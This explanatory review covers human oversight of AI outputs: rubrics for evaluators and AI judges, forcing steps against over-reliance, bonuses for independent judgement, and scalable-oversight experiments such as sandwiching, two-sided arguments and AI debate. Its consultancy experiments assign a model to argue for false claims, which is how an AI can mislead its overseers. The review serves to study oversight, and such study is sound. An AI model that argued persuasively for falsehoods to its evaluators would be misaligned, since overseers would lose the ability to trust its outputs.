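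Goldfarb and colleagues tested the method on AI answers about news. To judge neutrality, the experts settled on a flowchart in which the evaluator classifies the user's question before judging the answer. If the user asked for the case for one side of a debate, a one-sided answer is neutral, and refusing to give it counts as a failure. If the user asked an open question about what should happen, the same one-sided answer fails.

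Two experts who hadn't helped write the standards labelled each test set independently. The table gives their agreement as Krippendorff's alpha, another measure that corrects for chance, followed by an AI judge's score against the final expert labels. The team's minimum for expert agreement was 0.67.

| Standard | Expert agreement (alpha) | AI judge (F1) |
|---|---|---|
| Type of source, six categories | 0.83 | 0.81 |
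| Source is state-controlled | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Answer is neutral | 0.72 | 0.86 |
| Direction of political lean | 0.65 | 0.79 |

These figures show that experts can apply most of the standards fairly consistently, even on sensitive subjects. But no experts judged the same answers without the standards, so it's unclear whether the standards made them more consistent. Experienced journalists, for example, might already agree about which outlets are state-controlled.

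The study did compare guided and unguided *AI* judges. In detecting bad sources, an AI judge built on the experts' standards agreed with the expert consensus at a kappa of 0.79, while two AI coding agents that wrote their own rubrics reached 0.03 and 0.30. However, experts had used the same standards to create the answer key, and the agents never saw any expert labels, so the comparison favoured the guided judge. The guided judge's scores for the overall quality of an answer's sources correlated only modestly with the experts' scores (0.37).

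### One rule at a time

DeepMind split a broad standard into small questions before either system did, when it trained a chatbot called Sparrow in 2022. *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* describes 23 rules, such as "Do not offer financial advice", which the researchers kept short so that raters could understand each one on its own. A rater saw one rule, tried to get the chatbot to break it, and recorded whether it had.

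The researchers compared this with a single general rule against harmful statements. They collected 1,078 conversations, about half from people trying to break a specific rule and the rest from people trying to break the general one. Other raters then judged every conversation under every rule. Their agreement (alpha) was 0.53 on whether a conversation broke any specific harm rule and 0.37 on whether it broke the general rule. Both figures cover the same conversations, so easier material can't explain the difference.

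Specific rules also directed people's attention. Those trying to break the general rule seldom got the chatbot to give financial advice, even though their instructions listed it as an example of harm. The study tested rule-by-rule rating more directly than anything in the 2026 systems did, but it measured only whether raters agreed with one another.

### Judging by precedent

Some communities can recognise a violation more easily than they can define one. In *Case Law Grounding*, Chen and Zhang (2023) therefore gave evaluators past decisions to work from. They recruited 35 members of three Reddit communities to decide whether comments should stay up, and 60 crowd workers from two groups to rate how toxic social media posts were.

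One comment invited readers to join a Discord server for a Roblox game. In the rules condition, the evaluator read the written guidelines, ticked any that applied and made a decision. In the precedent condition, the evaluator saw 15 similar past cases and marked those that were good precedents for the comment. The procedure then calculated a decision from the marked cases.

A decision counted as accurate if it matched what the community or group had decided. Precedents beat rules by 16.0 to 23.3 percentage points in four of the five groups. In the fifth, a Reddit community where people ask whether they behaved badly, the difference was 3.3 points and could have been due to chance.

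Evaluators in the precedent condition also gave their own verdict, which didn't have to follow the cases they had marked. In the four groups where precedents had helped, these free verdicts were not significantly more accurate than those of people using rules. The gain appeared only when the procedure derived the verdict from evaluators' judgements of which cases were alike. The fifth group showed the opposite pattern, with free verdicts 20 points more accurate than those of people using rules. Chen and Zhang suspect that this community is unusual because it tolerates ambiguous posts, but they don't have enough data to confirm this.

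Following precedents also repeats old mistakes. If moderators used to remove harmless comments in a certain dialect, an evaluator who matches new comments well to past cases will help remove more such comments, and the accuracy score will go up.

### Comparing evaluators with and without guidance

Experiments that randomly assign people to judge with or without a written standard seem to be rare. The experiment by Malaviya and colleagues comes close to this design. Chance determined whether an evaluator received guidance. Unguided evaluators saw a question and two AI replies and chose the better one. Guided evaluators also saw up to ten facts about the user, such as a medical condition, level of expertise or preferred length, and checked whether each reply fitted each fact before choosing. For each of three pairs of models, three people judged the replies to each of 100 questions.

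The researchers measured how often evaluators sided with the majority. With the same replies in both conditions, guidance raised this figure from 71% to 75%, from 66% to 71% and from 71% to 74% for the three pairs of models. None of these gains was statistically significant. The starting figures were also low, since a two-to-one split already counts as 67%. When the models had the user's details while writing, agreement rose by 3 to 9 points and one of these gains was significant, but those evaluators were judging different replies.

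Evaluators given context were also less likely to justify their choice by style, length or tone. That is encouraging, but the questions had no answer key, so we can't tell whether these evaluators chose better replies. They received both new information and a list of checks, and either could have caused the change.

*RubricBench* has an answer key. Zhang and colleagues asked two experienced annotators to choose between two replies on 100 items. They chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Google's Gemini, where guessing would give 50%. The researchers had deliberately picked hard pairs, and in many of them the worse reply looked better. Nobody judged the pairs without a rubric, so it isn't clear how much of the 31-point gap comes from good rubrics helping and how much from bad ones misleading people. Either way, evaluators can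 follow a written standard and still often choose wrongly if the standard is poor.

### When evaluators agree on the wrong thing

A rubric can make evaluators more consistent without making them more accurate. In one *RubricBench* example, a user asks for fetishistic content about a real celebrity. The human-written rubric requires a refusal. The AI-written rubric has evaluators check whether the reply includes the requested details, so those who follow it carefully will agree with one another but wrongly accept the explicit reply and reject the refusal.

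A rubric that leaves out some kinds of error can limit accuracy even when all its criteria are sensible. Suppose an AI makes 20 errors and the rubric covers 12 of them. Evaluators who apply it perfectly and look at nothing else will agree with each other on every item, but they will catch only 60% of the errors. An unguided evaluator might have noticed some of the other eight.

*Agreement Without Alignment* (Han and Kim, 2026), a preregistered study of five AI judges, tested whether clarifying a rubric improves accuracy as well as agreement. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, one of the five, clarified the clauses on which the judges disagreed most. For news summaries, this raised agreement among the judges (alpha) by 0.069, while clarifying other clauses chosen at random produced little of that gain. The judges' ratings moved no closer to those of human experts, with an estimated change in correlation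 of −0.007. On medical conversations and everyday dialogue, neither agreement among the judges nor agreement with experts improved enough to meet the study's criteria.

The editing model was given the judges' disagreements but not the human experts' views. It could therefore settle on an interpretation that all the judges would follow but the experts might not share. A committee that rewrites a rubric by looking only at its own disagreements could do the same. This is a warning about the method and doesn't measure human error, since people may react differently from AI judges.

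Other work on AI judges also suggests caution. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that checklists brought some models closer to human labels and moved others further away. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) concludes from earlier research that rubrics can be reliable without being valid, meaning they consistently measure something other than what people wanted to know.

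Agreement still matters because disagreement limits accuracy. If each item has one right answer and two evaluators disagree on 30% of items, at least one of them is wrong on each of those items, so their average accuracy can't exceed 85%. Raising agreement raises that limit, but doesn't guarantee that accuracy improves.

A general question at the end of the rubric can help reveal problems that the specific criteria miss. In the Sparrow study, people probed the general harm rule in 566 conversations, and at least 19 of these revealed harms that no specific rule covered. However, raters agreed less about the general rule than about the specific ones. A clinic could ask nurses whether anything else in a reply worries them, and turn recurring answers into new criteria.

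The most direct remedy is to test the rubric on replies with known errors, including kinds its writers did not anticipate, and to measure q0 and q1 with and without the rubric. None of the studies above did this with people.

### Whose norms the rubric contains

When people disagree about values, one of the bottlenecks that Voudouris and colleagues list, there is no independent answer key to show which rubric is accurate. Researchers have handled this problem in several ways, each of which gives someone the power to decide.

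Goldfarb and colleagues choose panels with varied professional and political backgrounds, and they try to separate confusion from what they call "reasonable pluralism". When experts disagree because a definition is vague, the team rewrites it. Deeper disagreements go to a larger group, which votes if it can't agree. The final label doesn't record how close the vote was, so an AI judge trained on it will treat a close call as settled. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge this loss of information and plan to mark ambiguous cases in future. They also say that another panel of equally qualified experts might have set different standards.

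The *RubricBench* reviewers kept only the criteria on which annotators agreed. This avoids imposing one person's taste, but it leaves evaluators without guidance where people disagree about the standard.

Chen and Zhang let each group have its own standard. For example, they used separate toxicity ratings from people who had seen toxic content online and from people who had also been its targets. Local standards work well for a Reddit community, which has its own members and moderators, but are harder to use for a public chatbot whose reply may reach both groups.

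In Kaleidoscope, the team that runs the chatbot writes the rubric and decides what score is good enough. Tan and colleagues argue that no single threshold could suit every product, because an accuracy that is acceptable for a low-risk task may be too low for a risky one. Having the team set the standard makes it clear who is responsible. But the employees who depend on a human-resources bot appear in the workflow only as personas, and no step lets them object to a criterion.

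Leaving the norm unstated doesn't avoid the choice either. Malaviya and colleagues had an AI judge rate how well a model's default replies suited different users. The replies seemed to best suit people from Western cultures and those with middle or high incomes, though human ratings agreed with the AI's only weakly to moderately. An evaluator who knows nothing about the user may approve such a reply without realising that it suits some users better than others.

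## Making evaluators judge for themselves first

Evaluators with a rubric know what to look for, but they may still read the AI's answer first and then look for reasons to agree with it. Cognitive forcing functions are steps that make people think about a decision before they can accept a suggestion. The term comes from medicine, where examples include checklists, a pause before the final diagnosis, and a requirement to explicitly rule out an alternative.

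Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, apply the idea to AI advice. They start from dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking based on rules of thumb from slow, effortful analysis. Because analysis takes effort, they think people are unlikely to analyse each explanation that accompanies an AI's suggestions, although designers usually assume they will. They expect people to form a general impression of how good the AI is and to follow or ignore it on that basis. An explanation can then increase over-reliance, because its mere presence makes the AI look competent.

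### Three steps and the biases they target

Asking people to commit to an answer before they see the AI's should reduce anchoring. In *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (Welzel and Vincent, 2026), 47 people wrote about a short story, sometimes with an AI suggestion on the screen. When the suggestion was a complete answer, their writing moved closer to it in wording and sentiment. Because the suggestions were accurate, this is evidence that they influenced people, not that they caused errors.

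An independent first look may also help people notice what the AI left out, which is hard to notice from its output alone. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, in which clinicians follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they fail to act because the AI didn't prompt them.

Making people wait for the AI's answer is meant to discourage them from accepting it too quickly. During the delay, they may form their own guess and then check whether the AI's explanation supports it. But nothing forces them to do this, and they could spend the time on something unrelated.

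Making people ask for the answer is meant to reduce reactance, the tendency to resist unsolicited advice that contradicts one's own idea. Reactance leads people to reject good advice, so this step is partly meant to correct under-reliance. Buçinca and colleagues also hoped that people would pay more attention to an explanation they had requested.

Committing first has its own risk, confirmation bias. Bashkirova and Krpan (2024), in *Confirmation bias in AI-assisted decision-making*, found that psychologists trusted AI recommendations more, and accepted them more often, when these matched their own judgement. That is partly reasonable, since agreement between two independent judges is evidence that both are right. But if the evaluator and the AI make the same mistake, their agreement will make the evaluator surer of it.

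### The founding experiment

Buçinca and colleagues chose a task that people without special training could do. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to pick the ingredient highest in carbohydrates, then replace it with a low-carbohydrate ingredient that tasted similar. They made each choice from a list of about ten options, so guessing would get the first choice right about 10% of the time and both right about 1%.

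The researchers recruited 260 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and analysed data from 199. Most of those they excluded had repeatedly picked ingredients that weren't on the plate. Each participant worked through two blocks of 13 meals. Each block used a different interface and began with a practice meal. The AI was simulated and gave wrong advice on 3 of the other 12 meals in each block. On those meals it failed to recognise the main source of carbohydrates and suggested replacing something else.

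The experiment had six conditions. In one, people had no AI. In two others, they saw the AI's suggestion and explanation immediately, and one of these also showed the AI's confidence when the AI was uncertain. The remaining three added a forcing step. In the first, people made their own choice and could then update it. In the second, they waited 30 seconds for the AI's suggestion, and in the third, they had to click a button to see it.

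| Result | No AI | AI with explanation | AI with a forcing step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient to remove, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient to remove, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Both choices right, all meals | 17% | 35% | 33% |
| Both choices right, AI wrong | 18% | 3% | 9% |

On the first choice, forcing steps raised accuracy when the AI was wrong (q0) from 8% to 27%. The share of people who picked the AI's wrong ingredient fell from 64% to 48%. But people who worked without the AI got 49% of the same meals right, so the forcing steps recovered a little under half of the accuracy lost to the wrong advice.

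Overall accuracy rose by only 1 point, and all the groups with AI did worse than the AI's own 75%. A 19-point rise in q0 on a quarter of the meals should have raised overall accuracy by nearly 5 points, which implies that accuracy when the AI was right (q1) fell from about 72% to 67%. That estimate is rough because the published averages come from a statistical model, and the drop could be due to chance. It is still a reason not to assume that q0 rose without lowering q1.

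The three forcing steps did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than a 30-second wait.

People rated the interfaces with forcing steps as more complex than the plain explanations (2.95 versus 2.64 out of 5). They also trusted and preferred them slightly less on average, but these differences were not significant. Correlations provide stronger evidence that people dislike what helps them, since participants performed best when the AI was wrong with the interfaces they trusted and liked least.

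Buçinca and colleagues also compared participants above and below the median on need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the AI was wrong, forcing steps raised the share of people with high scores who got both choices right from 2% to 11%. For people with low scores, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. The researchers conclude that forcing steps may widen the gap between the two groups. But on the first choice alone, the gains were similar, at 21 points for people with high scores and 17 for people with low scores, so the evidence for a widening gap is weak. Yet the people with high scores were the ones who trusted and liked the forcing steps less than plain explanations.

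### Later tests and failures

More recent results are mixed. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments and found that attempts of all kinds to improve people's reliance on AI helped in seven, hurt in five and had no clear effect in six.

De Jong, Paananen and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making*, withheld part of the AI's explanation so that people would have to work out the rest. In one study, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network, and in another, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations reduced it more. If the missing part would help someone spot the error, it seems better to show it than to make them work it out.

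In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested forcing questions with 214 participants, who reviewed plans and drafts that OpenAI's GPT-4o had produced for five writing tasks, such as analysing product reviews or tidying up meeting minutes. Three of the plans contained a planted error, which carried over into the draft. Everyone first rated how ready the output was. The control group then clicked "Proceed", while the others answered a question about what the AI had assumed, a question about what would happen if the plan's most important step changed or failed, or both.

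People who answered the question about assumptions missed fewer errors than those who answered the "what if" question. Neither group differed significantly from the control group, so the finding that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance" rests only on a comparison between the two kinds of question. Participants nevertheless thought the "what if" question was more helpful.

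In a second analysis, which adjusted for differences between people and tasks, the assumptions question lowered the odds of accurate feedback by more than half compared with the control group. The order of the four groups is exactly the reverse of the order in the raw results, and the tasks that looked hardest now look easiest. The researchers may have coded right and wrong backwards in one of the analyses. If the mistake is in the adjusted analysis, the assumptions question more than doubled the odds of accurate feedback. The published results don't show whether the question helped.

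In the experiment on AI-assisted diagnosis discussed earlier, requiring physicians to make their own assessment did not improve oversight. *Who Does What?* (2026) warns that forcing steps may even worsen automation bias. It cites a study of steps that pushed people to consider their own decision first, to help them deal with language models' fabrications.

Doing the work oneself may matter more than doing it before seeing the AI's response. Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models*, observed how people used a chatbot during tasks such as quizzes. The least over-reliant people often read its response once, made sure they understood it, and then completed the task themselves. The most over-reliant kept going back for help. The first group still thought for themselves, even though seeing the response early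 exposed them to anchoring. They may also have relied less on the chatbot because they knew more about the subject.

### DocuEval, a procedure for reviewing documents

Committing to a judgement first is simple when the task has one answer, but reviewing a long document requires many judgements. *DocuEval* (Zhang, Lu and Zhu, 2025) describes a tool that organises these judgements by criterion. The researchers, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, designed it for jobs such as reviewing research papers and assessing grant proposals.

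An organisation first uploads its criteria and any example evaluations and reference standards. The AI then evaluates the document on each criterion separately. Human reviewers must complete their own evaluation before they can see the AI's. The tool then places the two side by side and highlights the differences. For every criterion, the AI's evaluation includes a justification, excerpts from the document, and links to the relevant policies or guidelines. Reviewers can add notes or flag faulty reasoning, and the tool logs their corrections to improve later evaluations.

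Suppose a reviewer gives a paper 2 out of 5 for rigour because it has no control group, and the AI gives it 4, citing a passage that describes the large sample. Because the scores differ, the reviewer knows to check whether the AI's evidence answers the objection. The passage is real but doesn't answer it, so the reviewer can keep the score of 2. If the AI had instead quoted a description of a control group in an appendix, the reviewer would have a good reason to change the score.

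Highlighting disagreements also leaves reviewers with little reason to recheck the criteria where they agree with the AI, even though both may have missed the same flaw. It would be sensible to have reviewers check the evidence on a few of those criteria too.

Zhang, Lu and Zhu designed a process in which reviewers write their own evaluation before seeing the AI's. Their demonstration simulates the review of one software engineering paper, using a conference's published criteria, and shows how to set up the tool and what the AI's evaluation looks like. No human reviewers took part, so there is no evidence yet on whether writing their own evaluation first helps reviewers catch the AI's errors.

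### Why ordinary rewards favour deference

Forcing steps are based on the idea that people over-rely on AI because they fail to think. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, argue that over-reliance can also be a rational response to how people are paid. Thinking takes effort, and under ordinary rewards a right answer earns the same whether the person worked it out or copied it from the AI. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) similarly argues that people may default to the model's output without checking it when a task demands more time and attention than they have.

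In the model that Holstein and colleagues use, a person either accepts the AI's answer or solves the problem alone. A right answer earns a reward γ, a wrong one costs a penalty β, and solving costs effort λ. If the AI is right with probability P(AI) and the person with probability P(H), accepting pays at least as well as solving when:

P(AI) ≥ P(H) − λ / (γ + β)

Suppose the reward and the penalty are both 10 and the effort of solving the task is equivalent to losing 2, which makes the last term 0.1. Someone who would be right 75% of the time then does better by accepting the answers of any AI that is right more than 65% of the time. If the AI is right 70% of the time, accepting its answer is worth 4 on average, while solving the task is worth 3. The organisation would prefer the human answer because it is more accurate, but the person has to make the effort of producing it.

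According to the formula, raising the stakes, which increases γ + β, or making answers easier to check, which reduces λ, should reduce the bias towards deference. Holstein and colleagues instead change the pay for solving by adding a bonus θ for solving a problem correctly without accepting the AI's answer. The bias disappears when θ = λ / P(H), which is about 2.7 in this example.

They tested the bonus with 180 people recruited online, 60 in each of three groups. Participants had five minutes to sort up to 30 distorted photographs into 16 categories. For each photograph, they saw the AI's answer and confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the problem themselves. The control group earned 6p for every right answer. The second group earned 3p for every right answer, plus a 3p bonus if they had solved the image themselves. The third group also earned 3p for every right answer,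 but their bonus for solving an image correctly themselves was 6p and applied only when the AI's confidence was low.

| Result | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus where AI confidence is low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer directly | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Overall accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Accuracy where people outperform the AI | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Accuracy where the AI outperforms people | 81.4% | 84.1% | 87.1% |
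| Chose to solve, then gave the AI's answer | 17.3% | 45.4% | 31.8% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

Both bonuses clearly made people accept the AI's answer less often, including on images where people outperform the AI. The targeted bonus also improved accuracy, most of all on those images. Holstein and colleagues report even the 1-point overall gain as highly significant, but a gain of that size is 0.09 standard deviations, which would normally be well within chance with 60 people per group. Their method of weighting participants seems to have made the estimates look more precise than they were.

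The bonus on every image encouraged people to choose to solve images even when they agreed with the AI, and some participants said they did this just to collect the money. Some matching answers were honest, because people who work through an image themselves will often reach the same answer as the AI. But the drop in acceptance still overstates the increase in independent thinking.

People with the targeted bonus were right slightly more often than those without a bonus, but they completed fewer images and reported a higher mental load. Multiplying accuracy by the number of images completed gives about 15.4 right answers per person with the targeted bonus and 16.3 without a bonus.

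This experiment also differs from the forcing designs because people could see the AI's answer before deciding whether to solve the image, so the bonus did nothing to prevent anchoring. An organisation could both hide the AI's answer and pay for correct independent judgements. It would need to know the right answers to at least some items, which Holstein and colleagues note is easier where organisations log decisions and eventually learn the outcomes.

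### Weighing the costs

The most predictable drawback is the extra time. A 30-second wait on each of 1,000 outputs adds more than eight hours. Having evaluators commit to an answer first can take far longer, because they have to do the task themselves, and much of the reason for using AI may be to avoid that. It also helps only if they can do the task reasonably well. In the meal experiment, unaided participants answered correctly in almost half of the cases the AI got wrong, so they had useful judgements to protect. A layperson's first guess about surgery may be little better than chance, although researchers may still want to record it, as they did in one study before people read arguments for both answers.

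Irritation matters most when people can easily quit. Giuseppe Riva, a psychologist at the Catholic University of Milan, told Communications of the ACM, in *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, that professionals in healthcare or law may tolerate such friction, but consumers typically abandon systems that demand more thought. Paid raters can't easily quit, but they can enter a careless first answer.

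The least visible drawback is that evaluators may reject more right answers. In the meal experiment, forcing steps raised q0 by 19 points and seem to have lowered q1 by about 5. If those figures held elsewhere, overall accuracy would rise only when the AI was right less than about 79% of the time. With an AI that was right 95% of the time, overall accuracy would fall by nearly 4 points. Forcing steps could still be worthwhile in medicine or safety testing, where missing an error may do far more harm than rejecting a right answer.

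Buçinca and colleagues suggest limiting these drawbacks by using forcing steps only where they are likely to improve the decision, but it is hard to know where that is. Yang and Ma (2026), in *Capability-Conditioned Scaffolding for Professional Human–LLM Collaboration*, object that prompts to reflect rely on people recognising when a question is beyond their competence, which professionals often don't in fields close to their own. They propose that the system intervene more in subjects outside the user's recorded expertise, but they tested only whether language models followed this rule, not whether it helped people. Using the AI's confidence to decide when to add forcing steps, as in the targeted bonus, avoids relying on people's self-knowledge. But it would miss errors the AI makes confidently, so evaluators would still need to judge a random sample of high-confidence answers for themselves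 first.

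## Questioning the model and reading arguments for both answers

Evaluators who commit to their own answer before seeing the AI's still have to judge the AI's answer. They can question the model about it, or they can read an argument for each possible answer instead of only the case for the model's answer. In both cases, they have to draw a sound conclusion from text that an unreliable model wrote.

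### The first chat experiment

Bowman and colleagues used two sets of four-option questions for the sandwiching demonstration in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. MMLU contains exam questions from high-school to professional level, many of which need specialised knowledge. QuALITY tests comprehension of a text of about 5,000 words, which normally takes 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had only five minutes, so they needed the model's help to find the relevant passages.

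The model was a chatbot from Anthropic with 52 billion parameters. Participants could ask it anything, and a reset button cleared its memory of the conversation but left the text on the screen. Resetting was useful because the model rarely contradicted itself within a conversation, so one early mistake could shape all its later replies. After questioning the model, participants chose an answer, rated their confidence and saw the correct answer.

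Five people worked on each of the two sets of questions. Bowman and colleagues excluded the best performer on each set because both outscored the model without help, and sandwiching requires participants who do not. The other four people on each set each answered 100 questions with the model and then a different 100 without it.

| Who answered | MMLU | QuALITY (five minutes) |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
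| Model, asked directly | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Model, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| Weighted vote of four people with the model | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

In the best prompting method, the model wrote out its reasoning 20 times and gave the answer from the version that an automatic scorer rated highest. People using the model still scored about 10 points higher than this method.

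Bowman and colleagues did not report accuracy separately for the questions the model got wrong (q0), but the totals give a minimum for it. Even if participants had accepted all of the best-prompted model's right answers, they would have needed to correct nearly 30% of its errors to score this well. That figure is rough because the model answered many more questions than the participants did.

Participants described what had worked for them. On MMLU, they asked the model for facts and definitions before asking for an answer. One said this helped to avoid being "primed into believing false answers". They also turned each option into a separate true-or-false question, resetting the conversation between questions, and looked for inconsistencies in the answers. They asked the model to show its working, and learned to trust its facts more than its arithmetic or long chains of reasoning. On QuALITY,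 they asked for a quotation and searched the story to check that it was real.

These are people's own accounts of their success. Everyone was free to use any strategy, so the experiment can't show which of them helped.

Access to the model also made people answering MMLU questions overconfident. Their average confidence rose from 54% to 80%, while their accuracy rose from 57% to 75%. When the weighted vote reached the highest possible confidence, 99%, it was right only 81% of the time.

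### A simpler explanation for the gains

Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and counted the messages participants sent. On MMLU, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages on questions they got right and 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best when they sent no messages, and were significantly less likely to be right when they sent more than one. They were also less likely to be right when they used the reset button, although resetting was central to the cross-examination they recommended. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

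This fits partial deference, which means answering the questions you know and accepting the model's answer on the rest. For a rough estimate of the score this would produce, suppose people either know an answer or guess among the four options. To score 57.2% alone, they would have to know about 43% of the answers. If they deferred on the rest, and the model was right on 57.2% of those, they would score 75.6% in total, close to the actual score of 75.4%.

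The close match is partly luck, because people often half-know an answer and the model probably does worse on questions that people find hard. But the calculation shows that the pair could have done this well without anyone judging whether the model's arguments were sound.

The message counts can't prove that this is what happened. Hard questions lead to more messages and also to more wrong answers, so long conversations would tend to have low accuracy even if questioning the model helped. To separate the effect of questioning from the effect of difficulty, researchers would need to randomly assign people to ask the model more or fewer questions.

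On QuALITY, Recchia and colleagues found no relationship between messages and accuracy in either the original data or the repeat. The rule would have been of little use there because few people could know the answer without reading the story, but people could check the model's claims against the text.

A formula shows how quickly the gain from this rule shrinks as models improve. If a person knows a share k of the answers and the model is right with probability p on everything else, the rule's accuracy is:

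k + (1 − k) × p

If the model is also right with probability p on the questions the person knows, the gain over the model alone is k × (1 − p). With k at 43%, the gain is about 18 percentage points for a model that is right 57% of the time, but about 4 points for one that is right 90% of the time.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes that people are as likely to know the answer to a question the model gets wrong as to any other question. As models learn most of what ordinary people know, a growing share of their errors will be on questions people can't answer. Someone who follows the rule will then accept nearly all the model's errors, and q0 will fall towards zero.

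### Arguments for both answers

Recchia and colleagues then ran an experiment in which participants could draw on little prior knowledge. They recruited 192 people online and gave each of them four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban. The legal and medical questions came from an exam-preparation book and a surgery textbook. For Lojban, participants chose between a grammatical sentence and a scrambled version of it. The researchers selected the questions so that the model, when asked directly, got exactly three of each person's four right, but they told participants only that it was right most of the time.

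Everyone first gave a probability for each answer. Half of them, chosen at random, then read two arguments written by a model, one for each answer. After that, everyone questioned the model as they liked, without web access, and gave a final probability. They typically spent about seven minutes on each question.

Both groups received instructions on the questioning strategies from Bowman's experiment, such as asking about specific facts, resetting the conversation and testing each option separately. The comparison between the groups therefore tests the effect of the arguments, not the strategies.

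Earlier psychology experiments found that people show less confirmation bias when they explicitly consider the opposite possibility. Showing evaluators arguments for both answers applies this idea to AI. Evaluators read in the instructions that only one answer could be right, so at least one argument had to be flawed. They also read that both arguments might be flawed, so finding a flaw in the argument for A did not prove that B was right.

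| Who answered | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| People before any help | 55% |
| People who questioned the model | 69% |
| People who read both arguments and questioned the model | 73% |
| Model alone | 75% |

Across both groups, people with assistance scored 71%, significantly less than the model alone. Those who only questioned the model clearly scored below it. For those who also read the arguments, the gap with the model could be due to chance, but so could the 4-point difference between the two groups.

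The arguments seemed more useful when the model was wrong. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and together they answered 72 of these 192 questions correctly, so q0 was 37.5%, worse than a coin toss. Overall accuracy was 71%, which implies that they answered about 82% of the questions the model got right correctly (q1).

People who had read both arguments did much better than the others on the questions the model got wrong (p < 0.001). With about 96 of these questions in each group, a p-value this low suggests a gap of more than 20 points, which should have raised overall accuracy by more than 5 points. The groups differed by only about 4 points overall, so the arguments may have slightly lowered q1, although Recchia and colleagues did not detect a drop.

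This comparison was exploratory, meaning the researchers had not planned it before they saw the data. Unplanned comparisons are more likely to produce false positives, and the planned tests found no benefit from the arguments. The gain in q0 is therefore a good reason to run another experiment but isn't an established effect.

It's also unclear whether the arguments helped people recognise errors or just made them more cautious. Someone who started at 50% and moved by the average amount would have ended up about 83% sure of the model's answer after only questioning the model, and about 74% sure after also reading the arguments. But the arguments did not significantly widen the gap between how far people moved towards the model's right answers and towards its wrong ones.

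Recchia and colleagues point to a similar result from Kenton and colleagues, who used weak AI models as judges. Reading arguments for both answers made those judges more accurate when the overseen model was wrong and less accurate when it was right, with no consistent overall gain.

The longer version of the paper is inconsistent about which model scored 75% and wrote the arguments. The main text names OpenAI's gpt-4-0613, but an appendix names GPT-3.5. Participants chatted with gpt-3.5-turbo-0301. GPT-3.5 was probably used throughout, since the researchers' analysis of the conversations also treats gpt-3.5-turbo-0301 as the model that originally got the questions wrong. If GPT-4 set the 75% benchmark, participants were questioning a weaker model than the one they were compared with, so their falling short of 75% would be less surprising.

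### What happened to people's confidence

People who read both arguments had worse calibration. A well-calibrated person is right about 80% of the time when they say they are 80% sure. Recchia and colleagues measured calibration with the Brier score, which also depends on how well people separate right answers from wrong ones. For a yes-or-no event, *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) defines the score as the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

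Suppose someone gives answer A a probability of 80%. If A is right, the outcome counts as 1 and the score is (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04. If A is wrong, the outcome counts as 0 and the score is (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64. Lower scores are better, so a confident mistake gets a much worse score than a cautious one.

People who read both arguments scored 0.376 on average, compared with 0.329 for those who only questioned the model (lower is better). Recchia and colleagues don't state their scale, but they probably added the squared errors for both answers, which doubles every score. On that scale, someone who always said 50% would score 0.5. Without the doubling, that person would score 0.25 and beat both groups, which is hard to believe when participants were right about 70% of the time.

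Recchia and colleagues explain that the people who only questioned the model were more confident in its answers, which were usually right. The Brier score therefore has the same weakness as overall accuracy. When the model is right on three-quarters of the questions, trusting it improves the score on most of them, even if that trust makes people miss the errors.

Someone who always gave the model's direct answer a probability of 75% would score 0.375 on the doubled scale. The people who read both arguments did no better, though they spent about seven minutes on each question.

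### Newer tests of hearing both sides

Recchia and colleagues' arguments did not respond to each other. In a debate, each side can answer the other's points, which might help readers find the flaws. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, as part of a set of experiments with 507 people. The questions covered scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. About half the participants started with a false general belief about their topic, for example that supersonic passenger aircraft never existed.

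Participants chose between two claims, read a debate about them and chose again. Two copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 each argued for a different claim, in three turns of up to 100 words. In a comparison condition called consultancy, participants instead questioned a single copy that the researchers had assigned to argue for either the true or the false claim.

| What participants did | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
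|---|---|---|
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Questioned one model | 51.3% | 48.8% |

The improvement after debate was statistically significant but less impressive than it looks, because the debate group started well below the 50% that guessing would give. If the debate had only made people doubt their false beliefs and guess instead, accuracy would still have risen by almost 9 points. The percentages suggest that the group had about 90 people. With so few, a final score of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing, or than the final score of the people who questioned one model.

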